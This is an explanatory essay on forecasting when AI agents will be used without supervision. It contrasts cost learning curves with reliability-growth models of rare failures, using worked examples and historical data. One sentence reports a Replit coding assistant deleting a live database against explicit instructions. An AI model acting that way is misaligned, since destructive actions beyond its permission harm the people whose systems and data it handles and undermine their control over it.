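# Cost learning curves versus long-tail reliability in forecasting AI deployment

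## What do forecasts of AI agent deployment try to predict?

Forecasts of AI agent deployment estimate when businesses, governments and private users will hand regular work to software that does it largely by itself. Employers plan hiring around these estimates, and investors and regulators act on them years in advance. Forecasters can extrapolate either the falling cost of the technology, as analysts have long done for manufactured goods, or its falling failure rate, as engineers do when they test a new machine. The two methods can give dates many years apart for the same agent.

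Published forecasts often don't make clear what will have happened by the date they name. The research firm Gartner predicts that agents will make 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, and that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, according to a Reuters report cited in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Both predictions could come true. But the 15% would include decisions by software that settles routine refunds whether it gets one in twenty wrong or one in a million, and a company would treat those two error rates very differently.

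### Agents and the three dates

An AI agent usually means a program that uses a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) to work towards a goal in steps. It reads a file or web page, chooses an action such as running code or sending a message, and uses the result to choose the next one, until it finishes or abandons the task. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition. It notes that OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes whether the model directs its own steps and choice of tools. A program that looks up one fact and one that works alone for a day can both count as agents, so a loose forecast of "widespread agents" may come true without much having changed.

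A forecast of when agents will do a job can predict one of three dates. The first demonstration is the day a system does the job once, in a test or before an audience. Supervised use starts when people rely on the system for real work but someone still checks each result. Unsupervised use starts when people stop checking every result, though they may still do spot checks.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, makes a similar division. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It separates the moment a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its use in common products and from measurable effects on society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts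 no major effect on jobs until 2045 may then both be right. The study also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap comes from the difference between the questions, not from a difference in the technology, and part of it is due to wording, to which such surveys are very sensitive. Forecasters have since moved their dates much earlier.

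Sarma and colleagues treat all regular use as one stage. For agents, it is useful to split that stage by whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect, for reasons given in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). A reviewer catches the errors, so coding assistants could spread widely despite their mistakes. When the output is the final action, every mistake reaches the customer or the database. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own.

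The gap between a successful demonstration and deployment can be long. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, recounted the field's history in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, Karpathy had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project. He thought the product was very close, "and then it still took a long time".

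Different tasks can reach these milestones at different times. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as partly the designer's choice. A developer can make a very capable agent stop at regular intervals for a person's approval, or let a much weaker one run alone on simple, narrow tasks. A single date for the unsupervised use of "agents" is therefore at best an average across kinds of work.

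### Cost, reliability and the long tail

Unit cost is the cost of producing one unit of output, such as an aircraft, a kilowatt-hour or, for an agent, a finished task. AI companies usually quote prices per token, a fragment of a word, but cheaper tokens lower the cost of a task only if the agent doesn't use correspondingly more of them. A learning curve describes how a technology's unit cost falls as producers make more of it. The usual formula, Wright's law, has the cost drop by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Because the curve relates cost to cumulative production, a forecaster who wants a calendar date must also estimate how fast production will grow.

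Reliability is the probability that a system works correctly over a stated task or period of use. This probability depends on which task is stated. For example, if an agent gets each step of a job right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a ten-step job without an error only about 60% of the time.

Failure intensity is the expected number of failures per unit of use, such as per mile or per task. At 0.05 failures per task, a person who gives an agent twenty tasks a day sees about one failure a day, and a company that gives it 100,000 sees 5,000. Patel raised this point with Karpathy, saying that a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. A coding agent with the same record per unit of work would make its first mistake much sooner, because it produces code without a break.

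Engineers measure high reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a guide by the company's engineers to running large online services, gives the example of a service with 2.5 million requests a day, which may fail 250 of them at four nines. Safety-critical industries require far higher reliability, and Rabanser and colleagues note that the American aviation regulator has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The same gain in percentage points removes a larger share of failures when reliability is already high. A five-point rise removes a tenth of the failures if it starts from 50%, but half if it starts from 90%.

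The later nines of reliability are hard to reach because of the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together cause most of the remaining failures. If 1,000 such situations remain, and each occurs once in 100,000 tasks and makes the agent fail, together they cause 1% of all tasks to fail. Fixing one of them removes only a thousandth of those failures, and a tester has to run about 100,000 tasks to encounter it once.

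### One agent, two forecasts

Suppose a hypothetical AI agent enters suppliers' invoices into a company's accounts, a job that costs $10 an invoice when a clerk does it. Last year the agent cost $1 an invoice and got 90% of them right. This year it costs 10 cents and gets 95% right. Its cost per invoice has fallen by 90%, and its errors have halved, from 100 to 50 per 1,000 invoices.

A forecaster who looks at cost would expect the company to be switching to the agent already, with any delay due only to signing the contract. In one year the agent's cost has fallen from a tenth of the clerk's to a hundredth, and two more years at that rate would bring it to a tenth of a cent.

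A forecaster of reliability also needs to know how many failures the company will tolerate. Suppose an agent gets one entry in twenty wrong, its failure rate halves every year, and the company will stop checking its entries only at three nines, or one wrong entry in a thousand. Failures then have to fall fiftyfold, which would take between five and six years. If the company would settle for two nines, or one wrong entry in a hundred, it could stop checking in a little over two years.

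Both forecasters' figures are correct. Their dates differ because of the error rate at which the company stops checking, which neither trend line shows. Finding that rate requires studying the work itself, including what a wrong entry costs, who notices it and whether anyone can undo it.

### The cost view

The cost view holds that machines come into use once they are far cheaper than people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of it in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and said that lower prices lead to much more use. His example was the price per token, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, much faster than his tenfold rate. OpenAI's later *Building abundant intelligence* follows the same logic, with falling serving costs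 and growing demand reinforcing each other, and counts more than a billion active users. Although OpenAI sells the product, the price cuts and the users are real.

Employers already live with their staff's mistakes, and many will accept a machine that errs somewhat more often at a hundredth of the cost, so the case does not require a flawless agent. Software also spreads more easily than machinery. Patel suggested to Karpathy that serving one more copy of a model costs far less than building one more car, and Karpathy agreed that anything in the realm of bits is "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world.

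Lower costs can also improve reliability, which may be the best argument for the cost view. The company in the example could run the agent three times on each invoice, for 30 cents in total, and take the majority answer. If the errors were independent, this would cut a 5% failure rate to about 0.7%. Real errors are only partly independent. When Rabanser and colleagues ran each test task five times, agents often solved a task on some runs and failed it on others, so repetition can catch some of the failures. But it doesn't help with unusual invoices that the model gets wrong every time, and the long tail contains many of them.

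### The reliability view

On the reliability view, agents will come into use only when they fail rarely enough. Karpathy calls progress toward that point a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and in his experience each further nine takes the same amount of work. His team at Tesla gained two or three nines in five years. Google's engineers write that one step up in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before. If Karpathy is right, steady effort reduces failures by a steady percentage, and a forecaster can extend the trend. If the 100-fold increase is typical, progress slows, and extending the trend gives dates that are too early.

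The argument is strongest for work in which one failure can cost more than a long run of successes earns. Karpathy includes production software in this category because a single mistake can leak millions of people's personal data. Rabanser and colleagues describe how an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In such work, a company keeps employing a person to check the agent's work until severe failures are very rare. Even if the agent's price falls tenfold, the company still has to pay the checker.

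There is still disagreement about how well self-driving serves as a model for AI agent deployment. Patel objected that much of the delay in self-driving came from developing basic perception and common sense, which language models already have. Moving an agent to a new job should therefore be like moving a finished self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy doubted that language models already provide so much of what agents need, and expected it to take about a decade before agents could work like an employee.

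Part of that forecast was soon out of date. In February 2026, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Such a jump within a few months counts against the expectation that reliability improves at a steady pace. It bears most directly on supervised use, though, because a programmer who finds an agent good enough to work with may still review its code. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) reviewed Karpathy's reversal along with other evidence from the first half of the year. By then, models could complete software tasks that take a professional a full day, but they still struggled with complex real-world work. Wiblin counts the nature of this gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions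 in AGI forecasting.

### Organisations and rules

It is also possible that neither curve sets the date. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a long causal chain separates a gain in capability from its effect on society, and that benefits and risks arrive only with deployment. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan divides the chain into new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Each stage has its own speed limit. These limits include reliability, the time organisations need to rearrange their work, and the time laws and norms need to catch up.

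Medicine gives this view its clearest support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, software developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release. Diagnostic systems that match doctors' accuracy in research settings often need three to five years more for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. These systems are already accurate, at least on research data, and another copy of the software costs little, so neither a cost curve nor a failure curve would have predicted the delay.

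Sarma and colleagues point to a longer delay in American manufacturing, where productivity gains from electricity took two to four decades to show across the sector after factories first adopted it. They doubt that AI will repeat this delay. Software can reach users almost at once, as ChatGPT did when it gained 100 million within two months, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own installation.

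Organisations can also take permission back. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two waves of a survey that the news site VentureBeat ran among companies that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents said their company let agents make some changes to live systems with automated checks but no human review, or was preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56%. Agents did not become much more expensive or much less reliable in that month, and some of the drop may reflect who answered. Both figures also combine companies that had already dropped human review with companies that only planned to, so they overstate how much unsupervised use there was.

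## How do cost learning curves forecast, and how accurate have they been?

Wright's law, the usual form of the learning curve, gives a technology's unit cost as

cost = a·x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how steeply the cost falls. The percentage saved with each doubling of x, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−w).

If w = 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. A tenfold fall in cost requires cumulative production to grow by a multiple k, where k^(−w) = 1/10. This gives k = 10^(1/w), or about 1,300. A company that has built 1,000 machines, the latest for $10,000, would have to build about 1.3 million in total before one cost $1,000. That is a little over ten doublings, which would take about ten years if cumulative production doubled every year. At a constant 100 machines a year,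 it would take about 13,000 years.

Small differences in the learning rate therefore change the forecast greatly. Early studies tended to find a rate of 20%, which many analysts still treat as typical, but Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, call those early figures "almost surely symptoms of a sample bias". Their estimates for 51 products vary widely. The table compares three of them with the traditional 20% and shows how much production each rate implies for a tenfold fall in cost.

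| Technology | w | Learning rate | Cumulative production needed for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.85 | 44% | 15 times |
| Solar panels | 0.38 | 23% | 430 times |
| Traditional figure | 0.32 | 20% | 1,300 times |
| Primary aluminium | 0.21 | 13% | 71,000 times |

### Where the law came from

Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the relationship in 1936. He plotted the cost of building airframes against the number built, and on logarithmic scales the points fell close to a straight line, as they do for any power law. Hirschmann's *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964) repeats a report that the commander of the Wright-Patterson air base noticed a similar pattern in 1925. Thompson's *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (2012) says the idea was prominent in military procurement at least a decade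 before Wright's paper.

Thompson adds that Wright deliberately avoided calling the result a learning curve and proposed three explanations for it. The formula doesn't depend on any of them. Workers may get faster, or a larger factory may buy its materials more cheaply, and the cost data alone can't separate the two effects.

Wright's version also differed slightly from the modern one. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a US military study, his hypothesis concerned the average labour cost of all the aircraft built so far, whereas modern users usually apply the formula to the cost of the latest unit. The change matters little for forecasting, because both costs fall by the same percentage with each doubling. If the average cost follows a·x^(−w), the total cost is a·x^(1−w), and one more aircraft costs about (1 − w)·a·x^(−w), which is lower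 than the average by a constant factor.

### Extrapolating cost against time

A rival method ignores production and extends the cost along the calendar. It generalises Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the general form, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage a year:

cost = B·e^(−mt)

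Here t is time in years, m is the rate of decline, and B is the cost at the start. Altman's tenfold-a-year estimate for AI is a forecast of this kind.

The two methods look like competing theories, one crediting production and the other the passage of time. But Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that they coincide when production grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production follows x = A·e^(gt). Solving for time gives t = ln(x/A)/g. Putting this into the cost equation removes t and leaves

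cost = B·(x/A)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with w = m/g.

In the data of Lafond and colleagues, the cost of solar panels fell at a continuous rate of about 12% a year while cumulative production grew at about 32%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.38, the same exponent w that comes from fitting Wright's law directly. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, made the same comparison for 62 technologies and found that the two values of w agreed closely across the whole set.

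Production often grows exponentially, and cumulative production grows even more smoothly because one good or bad year barely changes the total. Lafond and colleagues show mathematically that Wright's law can clearly outperform a simple time trend only if the growth of cumulative production fluctuates a lot, which it rarely does. Past data therefore provide little evidence about whether Wright's law or the time trend is correct.

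The two forecasts diverge once a market fills up. If the growth of cumulative solar production slowed from 32% to 5% a year, Wright's law would predict that the yearly fall in cost slows from 12% to about 2%, while Moore's law would still predict 12%. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise production, because buying more panels makes later panels cheaper under Wright's law but not under Moore's law. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established that increased production causes costs to fall, partly because lower prices also lead people to buy more.

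### Tests on past data

Nagy and colleagues ran the first statistically rigorous comparison of these laws. Their database covers chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other goods such as beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested the formulas with hindcasts. For each year in a series, they fitted a formula to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Across several formulas and every possible pair of start and target years, this produced 37,745 forecast errors.

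Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that it was dropped from the comparison. When a data series is short, an extra parameter mostly fits noise. Computer hardware improved much faster than the other products but followed the same kind of curve, which is some reason to expect the method to work for AI.

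The errors were moderate at short range and large at long range. Nagy and colleagues measured the square root of the logarithmic error, which began at 0.16 to 0.19 and rose by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. A typical forecast therefore missed the price by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. If a technology gets 10% cheaper every year, a factor of 1.5 is about four years of price decline, so a forecast of when it will reach a given price would be off by about four years.

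In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tried to predict how large a forecast's error would be. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is a steady trend plus a random shock that permanently affects the cost. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, estimating each trend from only six years of data and forecasting up to 20 years ahead.

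For this model, the expected squared error, in logarithms, is

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

where K measures how much the yearly changes in cost vary, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is now the number of past yearly changes behind the estimated trend. The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which pile up as the years pass. The term τ²/m comes from having measured the trend itself imprecisely. A small mistake in the slope does little harm next year but grows with every year that the forecaster extends the line. With m = 5, the typical error is about 1.1K one year ahead, 5.5K ten years ahead and 10K twenty years ahead. Tripling the history to m = 16 brings the twenty-year figure down to about 6.7K.

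Forecast errors grew with distance into the future much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is because shocks tend to persist, with an unusually good year often followed by another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted and actual errors matched well. More than eleven years ahead, though, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast. This suggests that long extrapolations are a little too optimistic, although there is little data that far ahead.

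They also found that the faster a technology improves, the more its progress varies from year to year. Transistor costs fell about 50% a year with a K of 0.24, while polystyrene costs fell 6% a year with a K of 0.09. Forecasters of AI model prices, which have fallen even faster than transistor prices, should therefore expect large errors.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels has a wide range, even though it draws on 33 yearly price changes. Panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year. Their formula gives a median of about 15 cents per watt for 2030, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to just over a dollar. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

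Lafond and colleagues then extended the method to Wright's law. They left out two of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing because it lacked production data and electric ranges because production hadn't grown. The two laws again performed almost equally, and usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. However, the test favored Wright's law by using actual later production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. A real forecast would also have errors from predicting production, and the published error bands don't include these.

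### Curves against the energy models

The best evidence for learning curves comes from solar power, where other methods did much worse. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues applied the probabilistic version of Wright's law to historical data on solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen). For the first three, most later costs fell within the 95% range of the forecasts. Electrolysers had a short and erratic history, so their forecasts were less accurate and had wider ranges.

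Way and colleagues compared this record with the models that inform international climate policy. Nine teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the cost actually fell 15% a year. Over the decade, it fell by about 80%, compared with about 23% under the average projection. The projections were conditional scenarios rather than plain forecasts, but policymakers relied on them.

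Many of those models contained Wright's law, but the modellers had also limited how fast solar could spread and set a minimum cost for it. Actual costs repeatedly fell below that minimum. A Wright's law forecast published in 2010, without such limits, came far closer to the 2020 cost than any of the models' projections.

Experts fared no better than the models. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a 2021 study in which Meng and colleagues compared expert judgement with Moore's and Wright's laws on six energy technologies. Every method tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred, whereas Farmer and Lafond found that the curves were slightly optimistic at long range. This record is a reason for caution about the belief that AI's falling cost must soon level off, because people who expected the same of solar were wrong for decades.

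### From a price to a date of use

None of these tests measured whether the curves can predict when people will adopt a technology. Way and colleagues write that they "do not attempt to forecast deployment". They take deployment as given and forecast cost from it.

Using Wright's law to predict deployment is circular. The formula takes future production as an input, so the forecaster has to assume how widely people will use the technology to predict how cheap it will become, and then infers wide use from the low cost. Way and colleagues observe that small errors quickly grow when a model moves back and forth between cost and deployment in this way. Moore's law avoids this problem only by leaving production out.

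The closest thing to a deployment date in the cost literature is the year when one technology becomes cheaper than another. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival to solar panels that costs a third as much in 2013 and doesn't get cheaper. If solar prices fall 10% a year, the median forecast reaches the rival's price after about eleven years, and the error formula gives the probability that the prices cross in any earlier or later year. This date is useful if buyers regard the two products as interchangeable. The invoice agent in the earlier example is already the cheaper option, and a cost curve can't help the company decide whether to stop checking its entries.

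Cost data also capture quality poorly. A television's price doesn't measure improvements in its picture, and Farmer and Lafond had no practical way to correct for such changes across dozens of products. They see this as a reason to think better data would give better forecasts. The problem is more serious for an AI agent, because a price per finished task counts a wrong invoice the same as a right one.

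### What the databases leave out

Every hindcast above uses a list of technologies shaped by two filters, one of which is whether costs fell. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. They judged this from each technology's full cost series, which a forecaster at the start of the series would not have had. Way and colleagues estimate that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. The curves' good record therefore applies to technologies that kept getting cheaper, and a forecaster needs other reasons to expect that a new technology will be one of them.

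Nuclear power is a revealing case to leave out. Its cost rose by a factor of two to three over the period that Farmer and Lafond studied, and they note that making electricity cleaner and safer costs money, which has affected the cost of both coal and nuclear plants. When a failure can be catastrophic, demands for reliability can push up unit cost. One technology proves little, and construction costs rose for other reasons too, but the case is a reminder that trends in cost and reliability are not always independent.

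The other filter was sales. Nagy and colleagues included only products with at least ten unbroken years of price and production figures, so people must already have been buying them for a decade. Solar panels, for instance, were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958, when they cost hundreds of dollars per watt. They worked, and mainly their price kept them off ordinary roofs for the next few decades, so a falling cost curve was the right tool for forecasting such a product.

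The databases contain almost only products that already worked well enough to sell, so accurate price forecasts for 51 of them can't show how often poor quality, rather than price, delayed a technology's use. If a company in the 1990s had sold software that read invoices for a few cents each but made so many mistakes that customers gave up on it, it would have left no ten-year series, and no hindcast would include it. Plenty of promising technologies do disappoint. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges the breakthroughs picked by *MIT Technology Review* to have been poor forecasts.

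### Can cheap units buy reliability?

Defenders of the cost view can reasonably reply that cheaper units pay for testing and back-up, as well as for running the invoice agent three times. Solar power is again the best example. A panel produces nothing at night, however cheap it gets. But the scenarios modelled by Way and colleagues all have to supply the same energy reliably, and the one with a fast switch to renewables does so with batteries, a larger grid and fuels made from electricity. In that scenario, grid spending in 2050 is about $140 billion a year higher than if fossil fuels stay dominant, yet the expected cost of the whole system is lower, at $5.9 trillion a year against $6.3 trillion. These are model results, but they show that a cheap, intermittent source plus back-up can undercut a dependable one.

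The reply is strongest when people know what the failure looks like and can buy a remedy. Grid operators know that the sun will set, and a charged battery helps whatever causes a shortfall. Long-tail errors are harder to remedy because a company can't buy back-up against a mistake it hasn't noticed.

Testing can uncover such mistakes, and it costs less as agents get cheaper. Suppose a certain odd invoice turns up once in 100,000 and always confuses the agent. Running 100,000 test invoices costs $100,000 at $1 each and $10,000 at 10 cents each. But someone also has to check the results, and if that takes $1 of a clerk's time per invoice, it adds $100,000 at either price. The tenfold fall in the agent's cost then cuts the total only from $200,000 to $110,000, and a further tenfold fall would save just $9,000 more. Reliability engineers have found that failures, like costs, often decline along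 a power law as testing continues.

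## How do reliability-growth models forecast rare failures?

A reliability-growth model uses a system's record of failures so far to estimate how often it will fail after more testing. Engineers produce that record in a loop that the US Department of Defense calls "test, analyze, and fix". They run the system until it fails, note its total use in hours, miles or tasks, find the cause of the failure, change the design and test again. A National Academies panel that reviewed these models for the department in 2015 points out that early repairs tend to bring the largest gains, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up soonest. For an AI agent, the record would list each failure with the number of tasks completed by then.

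### Duane's straight line

In 1964 the engineer J. T. Duane plotted records of this kind from tests of aircraft equipment. He found that the average amount of use per failure, set against total use on logarithmic scales, lay close to a straight line. According to the US standards agency NIST, many other engineers have since seen the same pattern. If N is the number of failures after a total use of t, the line means that

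N/t = a·t^(−α)

where a is a constant and α measures how fast reliability grows. This is Wright's law with failures in place of cost and α in place of w. Like Wright, Duane in effect plotted an average, in this case the failure rate over all the use so far. The current failure intensity λ is lower by a constant factor, just as the latest aircraft costs less than the average one:

λ(t) = (1 − α)·a·t^(−α)

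In 1974 L. H. Crow gave Duane's line a statistical form by treating failures as random events whose average rate follows the line. A forecaster can therefore estimate α from the data with a margin of error and test whether the line fits. A US Army analysis office popularised the model, which became the standard for reliability growth in American defence procurement.

Suppose an agent fails for the first time at about task 100, for the fourth time at task 1,600 and for the tenth time at task 10,000. Its cumulative failures are growing as the square root of the number of tasks, so α is 0.5. After 10,000 tasks the agent has averaged one failure per 1,000 tasks, and its current intensity is half that, or one per 2,000. To reach one per 20,000, it has to complete a million tasks in total. At 1,000 tasks a day, it reaches one per 2,000 on day 10 and one per 20,000 on day 1,000. The next tenfold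 improvement would come about 274 years after the start.

These forecasts are very sensitive to α, and a reliable system produces few failures from which to estimate it. In Crow's model, the standard error of the exponent is roughly (1 − α) divided by the square root of the number of failures. With 20 failures and an estimated α of 0.5, it is about 0.11. Within one standard error of that estimate, the use needed for a tenfold improvement ranges from about 40 to nearly 400 times the present total.

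### A pool of faults

Duane's line describes a pattern without explaining it. Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, proposed a model for software that has a simple interpretation. A program starts with a limited number of faults, each is equally likely to show up in a given amount of use, and programmers remove each one when it first appears. The expected number of failures after a total use of t is

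m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the expected number of faults at the start and b is the rate at which each one shows up. Since a·e^(−bt) faults are expected to remain at time t, the failure intensity is ab·e^(−bt).

If an agent starts with 100 faults, and each shows up about once in 1,000 tasks and is fixed when it first appears, the agent initially fails on about one task in ten. After 2,300 tasks, about ten faults remain and the agent is about 99% reliable. After 4,600 tasks, about one fault remains and reliability is about 99.9%. By 6,900 tasks, the expected number of remaining faults is 0.1, so about nine in ten such agents would have no faults left. This forecast is doubtful in light of experience with real software, because it assumes that all faults are equally common.

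Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, made later repairs worth less than earlier ones. In their model, failure intensity falls by a constant percentage with each failure found:

λ = λ₀·e^(−φμ)

where λ₀ is the initial intensity, μ is the expected number of failures so far, and φ sets how much each repair helps. Because λ is also the rate at which μ grows with use, this gives a differential equation, dμ/dt = λ₀·e^(−φμ). Its solution is

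μ(t) = ln(1 + λ₀φt)/φ

λ(t) = λ₀/(1 + λ₀φt)

The number of failures keeps growing, but only logarithmically, and after long testing the failure intensity is close to 1/(φt). If an agent again starts by failing on one task in ten and each repair cuts the intensity by about 5%, each further nine of reliability takes about 46 repairs. The first 46 failures occur within 1,800 tasks, the next 46 by 20,000 tasks and the next 46 by 200,000.

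### The price of one more nine

The models therefore give very different estimates of how much use it takes to add a nine of reliability. In the table, an agent reaches 90% after 1,000 tasks, and the last column shows the total number of tasks it needs to reach 99.9%.

| Model | Failure intensity falls as | Use needed for one more nine | Total tasks to reach 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto, each fault showing up once in 1,000 tasks | e^(−bt) | 2,300 more tasks each time | 5,600 |
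| Musa–Okumoto, after long testing | 1/t | 10 times the total so far | 100,000 |
| Duane, α = 0.5 | t^(−0.5) | 100 times the total so far | 10 million |
| Duane, α = 0.3 | t^(−0.3) | about 2,150 times the total so far | 4.6 billion |

In Duane's model, adding a nine of reliability takes 10^(1/α) times the use so far. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range of α in industrial tests, so the multiple is usually between 46 and 2,150. *Models Commonly Used to Measure Reliability Growth*, from the engineering consultancy Quanterion, gives lower values, which imply slower growth. Most projects average between 0.25 and 0.4, and values above 0.5 are rare. Google's rule of thumb that a step up in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before matches an α of 0.5.

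The price depends on the mix of common and rare faults. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, explain why large programs improve so much more slowly than Goel and Okumoto's formula implies. A fault that shows up at rate r is still undiscovered after t tasks with probability e^(−rt), and if it is still there it adds r to the failure intensity. Now suppose fault rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many faults show up once in 1,000 to 10,000 tasks as once in 10,000 to 100,000. The density of faults at rate r is then k/r for some constant k, and the total intensity is

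λ(t) = ∫ r·(k/r)·e^(−rt) dr = k·∫ e^(−rt) dr = k/t

The two r's cancel, and the remaining integral over all rates is 1/t. After t tasks, testing has removed most faults that occur more than once in t tasks, and the much rarer ones cause few failures. Most remaining failures come from faults with rates near 1/t, and the number of such faults is about the same for any t. Reducing the failure intensity tenfold therefore takes ten times as many tasks. This holds as long as some faults are too rare for testing to have found them.

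Each additional nine of reliability takes more testing when a larger share of the faults are rare. If the number of faults grows about 3.2 times with each tenfold drop in frequency, the same integral gives a failure rate proportional to t^(−0.5), which is Duane's curve with α = 0.5.

A single fault's expected contribution to failure intensity, r·e^(−rt), is at most 1/(et), reached when r = 1/t. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) concluded in *A conservative theory for long term reliability growth prediction* that a program with N initial faults has an expected failure intensity of at most N/(et). After a million tasks, the bound for a program with 1,000 initial faults is about one failure per 2,700 tasks. The bound falls as 1/t, so a Duane curve with α below 1, which falls more slowly, must eventually rise above it. A system that stays on such a curve indefinitely must be gaining new faults, through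 bad repairs or a changing world, or have started with practically unlimited faults.

### Adams's rare faults

Real software has many rare faults. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of problem reports for nine of the company's large software products. He sorted the faults into eight classes by how long each would take, on average, to cause a problem. The average was 19 months of use in the most frequent class and 60,000 months, or 5,000 years, in the rarest, which contained about a third of all faults. Littlewood (2000) reproduces Adams's main table in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*.

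For the first product in the table, the two most frequent classes contain under 2% of the faults but account for about two-thirds of the expected failures, while the rarest third of the faults accounts for less than 1%. Repairing the 9% of faults that cause failures most often would remove nearly nine-tenths of the failures, close to one nine. The next nine would require repairing almost half of all the faults, many of which would take centuries to show up on a single computer.

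A single customer would take thousands of years to meet a given fault of the rarest class, but if 5,000 customers run the program, one of them will meet it about once a year. Cumulative use can grow very quickly for a popular product, an advantage that a widely used AI agent shares with IBM's software. But it helps only if the customer notices the failure and reports it.

Brady and colleagues compared their theory with Adams's figures. The rarer faults were spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale, as their 1/t law requires, while the common faults were skewed towards rarity in the way that produces an α of 0.5. Littlewood gives a separate example from tests of a military command system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds, which corresponds to an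 α of about 0.53. Littlewood reports similar diminishing returns in every data set his research centre had analysed.

### The march of nines

Karpathy told Patel that "every single nine is the same amount of work". If work means testing, this holds only in Goel and Okumoto's model, which assumes that all faults are equally common, whereas in a long tail some faults are much rarer than others. Under the 1/t law, each additional nine multiplies the total driving required by ten.

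The claim that each nine takes equal work is more plausible if work means repairs. In Musa and Okumoto's model, every nine takes the same number of repairs, though the wait for each failure gets longer. Engineers who diagnose and fix failures could well experience each nine as an equal effort, as long as someone else drives the miles needed to find those failures. On Duane's curve with α = 0.5, the claim doesn't hold even for repairs, because each nine takes a hundredfold increase in use, which produces ten times as many failures to repair.

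The claim can also hold in calendar time, for the reason Sahal gave for cost curves. If total use grows exponentially, as e^(gT) after T years, a failure intensity proportional to (use)^(−α) falls by a constant percentage per year, as e^(−αgT). Each additional nine of reliability then takes 2.3/(αg) years. If total use doubles annually, a nine takes 3.3 years when α is 1, 6.6 years when it is 0.5, and 11 years when it is 0.3.

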